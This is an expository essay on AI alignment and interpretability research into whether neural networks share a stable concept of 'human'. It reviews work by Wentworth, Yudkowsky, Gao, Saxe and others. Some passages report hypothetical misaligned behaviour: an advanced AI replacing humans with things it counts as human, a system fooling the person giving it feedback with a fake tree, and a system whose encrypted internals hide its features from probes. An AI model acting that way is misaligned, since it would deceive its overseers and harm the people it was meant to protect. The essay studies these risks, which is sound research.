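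Two units can correlate almost perfectly and still respond to different categories. Suppose one unit responds only to things that look human, and another only to things that are human by descent. Both are tested on 4,990 ordinary people, 4,990 ordinary things, 10 statues and 10 embryos. Each unit responds to 5,000 items, and they disagree only on the statues and embryos, so the correlation between them is 0.996. Most researchers would call them the same unit. If the test had left out the statues and embryos, the correlation would be exactly 1.

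The best evidence of a matching unit for a person comes from Goh and colleagues, who found a Donald Trump neuron in every version of CLIP they examined. This may only reflect how often he appeared in the training pictures. Face units also recur across networks, but Baek and colleagues found them even in untrained networks with random weights. Researchers would therefore need to compare any match between trained networks with matches between untrained networks of the same design. Punzo and colleagues found another form of agreement, animacy circuits in four language models, but these circuits distinguish people only from things.

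The features of sparse autoencoders are also difficult to match across models because they depend partly on the size of the autoencoder. If a feature for "human" appeared in one model but not in another, the researcher would first have to check that the difference came from the models rather than the autoencoders.

Some researchers test whether one network can use another's representations, which avoids the need to match units. In an early experiment that Huh and colleagues describe, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another, with a simple trained layer in between. A network trained on ImageNet and one trained on Places-365 performed well when joined this way. The networks' early layers were more interchangeable than their later ones. This is discouraging for a shared concept of a human, because early layers tend to represent edges and textures,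 and categories appear later.

The same method, known as stitching, works between images and text. Merullo and colleagues connected an image network to a language model with a single linear map, which can only stretch, rotate and combine directions. The language model could then describe pictures and answer questions about them. This is good evidence of a common structure, since such a simple map couldn't create the categories. However, the researchers fitted the map using captioned pictures, so they supplied the matches between images and text.

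A stricter test is to translate between two networks without any matched examples. One method learns a map in each direction and requires that an item translated from the first network to the second and back ends up where it started. The method therefore relies mainly on the shapes of the two representations to find how they correspond. Koepke and colleagues list several successes of this general kind, but caution that the experiments used restricted settings and do not scale to realistic collections of images and text. Two of the test sets they mention, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, have only 100 classes each. CIFAR-100 includes five classes of people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman), so a correct translation has to match people with people rather than with animals, vehicles or furniture, but it doesn't have to place anything that is only arguably human.

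Researchers could learn more from translation by applying it to a direction. They could fit a direction for "human" in one network using only clear cases, translate it into the other network, and compare how the original and translated directions classify statues and embryos. If the translated direction separated the clear cases but disagreed with the original on statues and embryos, the networks would share a rough category of humans but not its boundary.

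### Whether shared data explains the agreement

Nearly all of these networks learned from material that people made. People choose what to photograph, usually put a person or an object in the middle of the frame, and write about what interests them. Much of the text and many of the pictures come from the same websites. The networks' representations could therefore be similar because they all learned how people depict the world, rather than because the world has one structure that every learner discovers.

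Supporters of the platonic hypothesis can reply that images and text are very different kinds of data. DINOv2 was trained without captions and OpenLLaMA without images, but their neighbours still matched about 14 times as often as expected by chance. The colour experiment strengthens this reply, since nobody arranges the pixels of a photograph to match how words occur together. These results rule out the idea that networks agree only because they memorised the same examples, but the agreement could still come from a common human source. A photographer and a journalist at the same wedding both concentrate on the couple, and even cameras record colours in a way that suits human eyes.

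*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the hypothesis to networks that predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. The five environments involve tasks such as navigating a maze or moving a rope, and none contains people. Each predictor received its view of the environment through an existing image network. Over ten rounds of training, the predictors whose image networks were transformers mostly became more alike.

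The predictor that used a ResNet, an older design, did not become more like the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to its design, but it was also the least successful at planning in four of the five environments, so its weaker planning might explain the difference. The study also leaves the objection about shared data unanswered, because all the predictors in an environment learned from it. It does show that a shared task can make networks more alike, but only under certain conditions.

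*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an answer by comparing 14 models trained on EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The test recordings came from six people watching the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*. The researchers measured each model's ability by how well its representations predicted standard features of the EEG signal. Models that did better on this measure agreed more with models from other families, both on nearest neighbours and on the overall arrangement of the representations.

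The EEG models that scored higher on this measure also more closely matched language models given descriptions of the scenes, but only on the whole arrangement. The overlap in neighbours showed no consistent trend, which is the opposite of what Gröger and colleagues found for images and text. It was only slightly higher than when the researchers shifted one signal in time so that the scenes no longer matched. The study used six viewers and one series, so the result is suggestive at best.

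People don't compose brain recordings for an audience, so this agreement is harder to attribute to the habits of photographers and writers. But the recordings come from human brains responding to a programme that humans made, so the agreement can't show what a learner with no connection to people would represent. Although the programme is a comedy full of people, the published comparison doesn't test whether the models distinguish people from anything else.

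The objection damages the platonic hypothesis more than it damages the claim that AI systems share our concept of a human. If networks agree because they learned from what people photograph and write, their categories are probably close to those people use every day, which is what most instructions about humans require. But shared data makes the agreement weaker evidence, because networks trained on similar captions are not independent confirmations.

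An experiment could separate the effect of biological facts on a model's representations from the effect of how people describe those facts. Researchers could train two language models on texts that contain the same facts but use different words for disputed cases, such as calling an embryo an unborn child in one set and a cluster of cells in the other. If both models represented embryos at the same distance from newborns, relative to other living things, the facts would be the better explanation. If the distance changed with the wording, the models would have learned which cases a particular group of writers counts as human.

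## Whether the category would survive further learning

A network that classifies people exactly as we do today might stop doing so as it learns more. A successor that has read far more biology or developed its own theories could keep our category of humans, refine it or drop it. The outcome depends largely on where the category comes from. If "human" summarizes part of the world's structure well, more learning should strengthen the category. But a system that relies less on human writing could lose the category if networks have it only because that writing uses it.

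### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-developed case for survival comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he divides the idea into three claims:

1. *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, a short summary holds everything about the system that matters far away from it.
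2. *Human compatibility.* Those summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. *Convergence.* Many different kinds of learner come to use roughly the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth explains this largely by chaos. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until the positions can't be predicted. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so only these are useful to a distant observer. Similarly, the fact that someone is a nurse who starts work at eight might make a predictable difference in the next town, but the position of one molecule in her arm does not.

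Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to be roughly discrete, with gaps between them. His main reason is how fast people learn words. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he points out that a baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. Even with pictures of only 100 black or white pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible pictures, and a learner that considered every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples would need a label for every picture. Babies must therefore start with far fewer candidate meanings, spaced widely enough for an example or two to tell them apart. People who have never seen snow may lack the concept, but Wentworth thinks any two people who have it will have the same one.

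This explains well how people understand each other, but it is weaker evidence about AI. A baby and its parents have similar brains, so the short list of meanings might come from the brain rather than the world. Image classifiers that recognise sweaters by texture already represent sweaters differently than we do.

Wentworth thinks of a concept as a cluster of similar things, which can have a definite centre without a sharp edge. On this view, "looks human" and "human by descent" can be discrete even though they differ on only two of our eight cases. He gives the example of the whale, which lies at the edge of both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster. Once biologists could read genomes, descent became the more useful basis for most of their work, so they had good reason to group whales with mammals. For someone studying body shape, it is still more useful to group them with fish.

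Learning more about the cases at the centre of a cluster rarely removes them from it. People still classed trees as trees after microscopes showed that wood is made of cells. A waking adult should likewise stay at the centre of "human". Cases at the edge are more likely to move, as whales did when people stopped classing them as fish. A system that learned a lot of genetics might move embryos closer to the centre, while one that mostly held conversations might move emulations closer.

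### An alien conception of humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thinks advanced systems will probably kill everyone, doubts such systems will use our concepts at all. In a 2022 list of AI dangers, he called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of their disagreement to this point. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth writes, a powerful system whose goal was to keep humans around would apply its own conception of "humans". It could then replace us with something that needed fewer resources and that we wouldn't consider human. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%.

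In 2022, Yudkowsky used GPT-3 as his example and thought its contents would very likely not translate into anything a person could understand. The features that researchers have since found for bridges, people and emotions are evidence against this view of current language models. They are much weaker evidence about systems far more capable than people, which are his main concern.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky gave a milder version. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects concepts about what one can do with things to differ more, and reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, to differ most. "Easy to understand" is a reflective concept, because a system with nothing like effort may have no such category. He also considers human values heavily reflective.

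On this version, even a very alien system might have a category for members of the human species, because membership depends on bodies and ancestors. It is much less likely to have one for persons in the moral sense, because that notion depends on what we value. Another commenter objected that any system that predicts people has to represent their values, because these affect what people do. That is plausible, but the system could represent our values perfectly without applying them in its own decisions.

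### What people call human and what is human

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, makes a related distinction in *Some thoughts on human abstractions* between what people judge to be a tree and what is actually a tree. A network trained to predict people benefits most from copying the procedure they use to judge, errors included, because people will treat a good enough fake as a tree. It has less use for a concept of what is actually a tree. Gao suggests defining "actually a tree" as whatever people would conclude if they kept refining their understanding in ways they endorse, such as studying biology. He adds that this process might never reach an answer, or might reach the wrong one.

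For "human", suppose a museum has a wax attendant that every visitor mistakes for a person, and a child is asleep under a heap of coats that everyone takes for laundry. A robot that protects whatever people call human will guard the wax figure and may put a crate on the coats, while a robot that protects actual humans will guard the child and may treat the wax figure as an object.

Gao's argument is strongest where nobody discovers the mistake. Stories and news reports often reveal it later, for example when the child wakes up. To predict the rest of such a story, a model has to keep track of both what the visitors believe and what is under the coats, so training on text gives it some reason to learn the difference. But no later event reveals whether an embryo is a human in the sense that matters for protection. People who know all the biology still disagree, and there may be nothing to learn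 beyond what each group calls human.

A reader suggested to Gao that training a system with human feedback in a real environment would force it to connect words with things. Gao replied that the system could still fool the person giving the feedback, for instance by replacing a real tree with a papier-mâché one. Much of his remaining optimism comes from the possibility that some concepts are universal enough for the system to need them for its own predictions. But he expects the system's concepts to move further from ours as it becomes more capable.

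### When one agent's concept can be recovered from another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when such translation is possible. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. If the observations are two sets of coin flips, for example, a latent might be the coin's bias. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

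- *Mediation.* Once we know Λ, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
- *Redundancy.* Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

In symbols:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon, \quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon$$

Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty about Λ in bits, and *ε* is zero in the exact case and small in the approximate one. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, knowing about the molecules in one portion gives us almost no further information about those in a distant one.

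If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then the value of Bob's determines the value of Alice's. Bob's latent must contain everything the two observations have in common, or one observation would still give information about the other once his latent was known. Alice's latent is part of what the observations have in common, because it can be worked out from either one. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

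Natural latents are also the only latents that give Alice this guarantee whatever Bob uses. Bob might use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be recoverable from each one alone.

The result holds approximately when its conditions are approximately met. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair flip. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

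The paper has no example about humans, but we can construct one. Let the two observations be full descriptions of two random samples of 1,000 people. Either sample reveals the usual body temperature and number of chromosomes, the range of adult heights, and the fact that most people talk. If 10% of the population is left-handed, the figure in each sample will usually be within two percentage points of that. Once we know enough general facts like these, the details of one sample, such as a particular man's scar, tell us almost nothing about the other, unless the two samples include members of the same family. The general facts are therefore close to a natural latent. An agent that predicts both samples and explains what they have in common must represent these facts in some form, however alien its other concepts are.

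However, this latent doesn't determine who belongs in the samples, because whoever drew them had already decided whether to count embryos. Alice and Bob may agree on every prediction about an embryo, including its chromosomes, its lack of a brain in the first weeks and its chance of becoming a newborn, and still disagree about whether it is human. Each could work out which things the other calls human without adopting that category.

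Other choices of observation lead to different categories. Two cells from the same body each show that it belongs to the human species, whether it is an embryo or an adult. Two conversations with the same being each show that it can talk, even if it is a chatbot or an emulation. Each property satisfies redundancy for its pair of observations, so any latent that satisfies mediation for that pair determines the property. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either property as the meaning of "human".

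If an agent's new theory matches the old one's predictions about the two observations and explains everything those observations share, the theorem implies that the old natural latents can be recovered from the new theory. General facts about people should therefore survive as the agent keeps learning. But the function that recovers the latents may be very hard to calculate. In the interview with AXRP, Wentworth notes that a system could encrypt its inputs, work on what looks like noise, decrypt the answer and perform just as well. A linear probe might find nothing in such a system. He expects training to favour less perverse solutions, but the theorem doesn't cover how systems learn.

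### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out exactly how a very simple network acquires categories. The network has two layers of weights, and its neurons only multiply and add. Given an item such as a canary, it learns to predict properties such as the ability to fly.

The correlations between items and properties can be split into separate distinctions, such as animal versus plant and bird versus fish. Each has a strength *s*, which is higher the more of the data the distinction explains. Starting from almost no knowledge, the network comes within a small amount *ε* of the full strength of a distinction after a time of

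$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where *ε* is also the starting value. The constant *τ* is 1 divided by the product of the number of examples and the learning rate, and time is measured in passes through the data. With 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.00001, *τ* is 100. If *ε* is 0.001, three distinctions with invented strengths would take this long:

| Distinction | Strength | Passes through the data |
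|---|---|---|
| Living beings and objects | 4 | 207 |
| Humans and other animals | 1 | 691 |
| People and statues | 0.1 | 4,605 |

The learning curve for each distinction stays flat for a long time, rises rapidly and then levels off. After 1,000 passes, this network would separate people from dogs almost perfectly but would have learned the distinction between people and statues to only 7% of its full strength. A network with a single layer of weights would learn all three distinctions at roughly the same time.

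In this model, a category of humans would survive further learning from the same data, because the network adds finer distinctions without disturbing the broad ones. Its predictions about particular items can still get worse for a while. After the network learns what animals have in common, but before it learns how birds differ from fish, it predicts more strongly than before that a salmon can fly. That prediction weakens once it learns the difference. A network learning about people might likewise predict more strongly at first, and then less strongly, that newborns can talk.

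A rare category may never emerge at all. For separate categories hidden in noisy data, Saxe and colleagues define a quantity called coherence:

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

The category has *K*ₒ of the *N*ₒ items in the data and *K*f of the *N*f properties. Its properties occur with probability *p* in its items, and properties occur elsewhere with probability *q*. If *C* is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category.

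When *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, the first fraction equals 1. In a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items with 40 typical properties then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. If only 10 items belong to the category, perhaps embryos in data that otherwise describe adults and objects, the coherence is 0.32 and the network doesn't learn it. With 100 times as many items in the same proportions, the coherence of this smaller category rises to 3.2. More data can therefore lead a network to learn a category for cases that it previously did not learn to group. Tests on the smaller network can't show whether it would then treat those cases as a kind of human.

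The theory assumes that the starting weights are small, that the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and that the data stay the same. Its examples are animals and plants, with no category of humans. Simulations of more realistic networks also learned broad distinctions first, so this order isn't limited to linear networks. But the theory doesn't cover later training on different data, which changes the correlations that produce the distinctions.

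### Following features through training

To see how real models change, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint produce separate lists of features that are hard to match. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a study of how linguistic representations develop in language models, instead uses a crosscoder, which learns one list for several checkpoints and gives each feature a direction **d** in each of them. For two checkpoints, the relative length of a feature's directions indicates where it is present:

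$$r = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_2\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_1\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_2\rVert}$$

A value near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the first checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it belongs mainly to the second. A length of 3 in the first and 1 in the second gives 0.25. A feature for "human" with a value of 0.5 would be equally present in both, but its boundary could still have moved. For example, if the later checkpoint stopped treating coma patients as human, the lengths would hardly change because so few inputs would be affected.

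The choice of tool can also make features look more or less stable than they are. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines the weights that a small language model, Pythia-160M, uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next word. A sparse autoencoder trained on the finished model described that model's weights well but failed on early checkpoints. A dictionary of features trained on many checkpoints together worked for both early and late ones. A researcher with only the first tool might conclude that the early model lacked the features. The shared dictionary could make features look more stable than they are, because it has separate components for each checkpoint, and these may give different patterns the same label.

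Other researchers study how fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, changes a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues, cited in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), use crosscoders to identify concepts that chat fine-tuning introduces. The evidence about people is mixed. Most of the neurons that Yona and colleagues found for particular names survived chat training, but in other models the directions for truth and for attributing minds shifted. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows a feature for "human" or "person" from one checkpoint to the next.

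Such a study would need a scale that is comparable across checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a researcher could fit a "human" direction on clear cases, then set the average object at 0 and the average adult at 1. If newborns scored 0.9 halfway through training and 0.4 at the end, the category would have drifted, even if each direction separated adults from objects perfectly.

### Correct answers from fractured representations

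A network can give consistent answers and still have a category that further training would easily break. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and produces its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The second has the same architecture, but it started with random weights and learned to reproduce the skull through conventional training.

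The two pictures are practically identical. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides of the skull share most of their computation, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the conventionally trained network, symmetry appears only at the final layer. Varying a single weight in the Picbreeder network could change the size of the mouth or make the skull wink, while doing so in the conventionally trained network produced meaningless distortions.

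Kumar and colleagues describe the second network's representation as fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what one could do, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. They suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3, for example, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials, but each time counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. Such errors may disappear in larger models, but the researchers argue that the fractures behind them could remain.

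The counting example is weak evidence because GPT-3 might have added the same way both times and misread the second list. The skull networks are a clear demonstration, but they are tiny, and each represents a single picture.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that transformers, the design behind most current language models, prefer to represent independent parts separately. The experiments used artificial sequences generated by several parts. In one case, representing every combination of the parts' states would take 242 dimensions, while representing the parts separately would take only 10. Five independent parts with three states each would give these numbers, since 3⁵ − 1 = 242 and 5 × 2 = 10. But looking human and being able to talk are far from independent in ordinary data, so this preference doesn't guarantee that a model will separate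 them.

A fractured category of humans might consist of separate mechanisms for medical text, legal text and fiction, all of which give the right answers on ordinary cases. The animacy circuits that Punzo and colleagues found are consistent with something like this, since they failed when both the sentences and the nouns changed. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a term to the training objective that rewards more regular representations, and notes that no general method for encouraging them existed before.

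The category would also be harder to correct if it fractured into several mechanisms. Suppose a developer finds that a model leaves coma patients out of the category "human" and fine-tunes it on medical conversations until it includes them. The correction should carry over to a question about a patient's property rights if the model has a single mechanism for "human". But if it has several, the model could pass every medical test and still exclude coma patients on legal questions.
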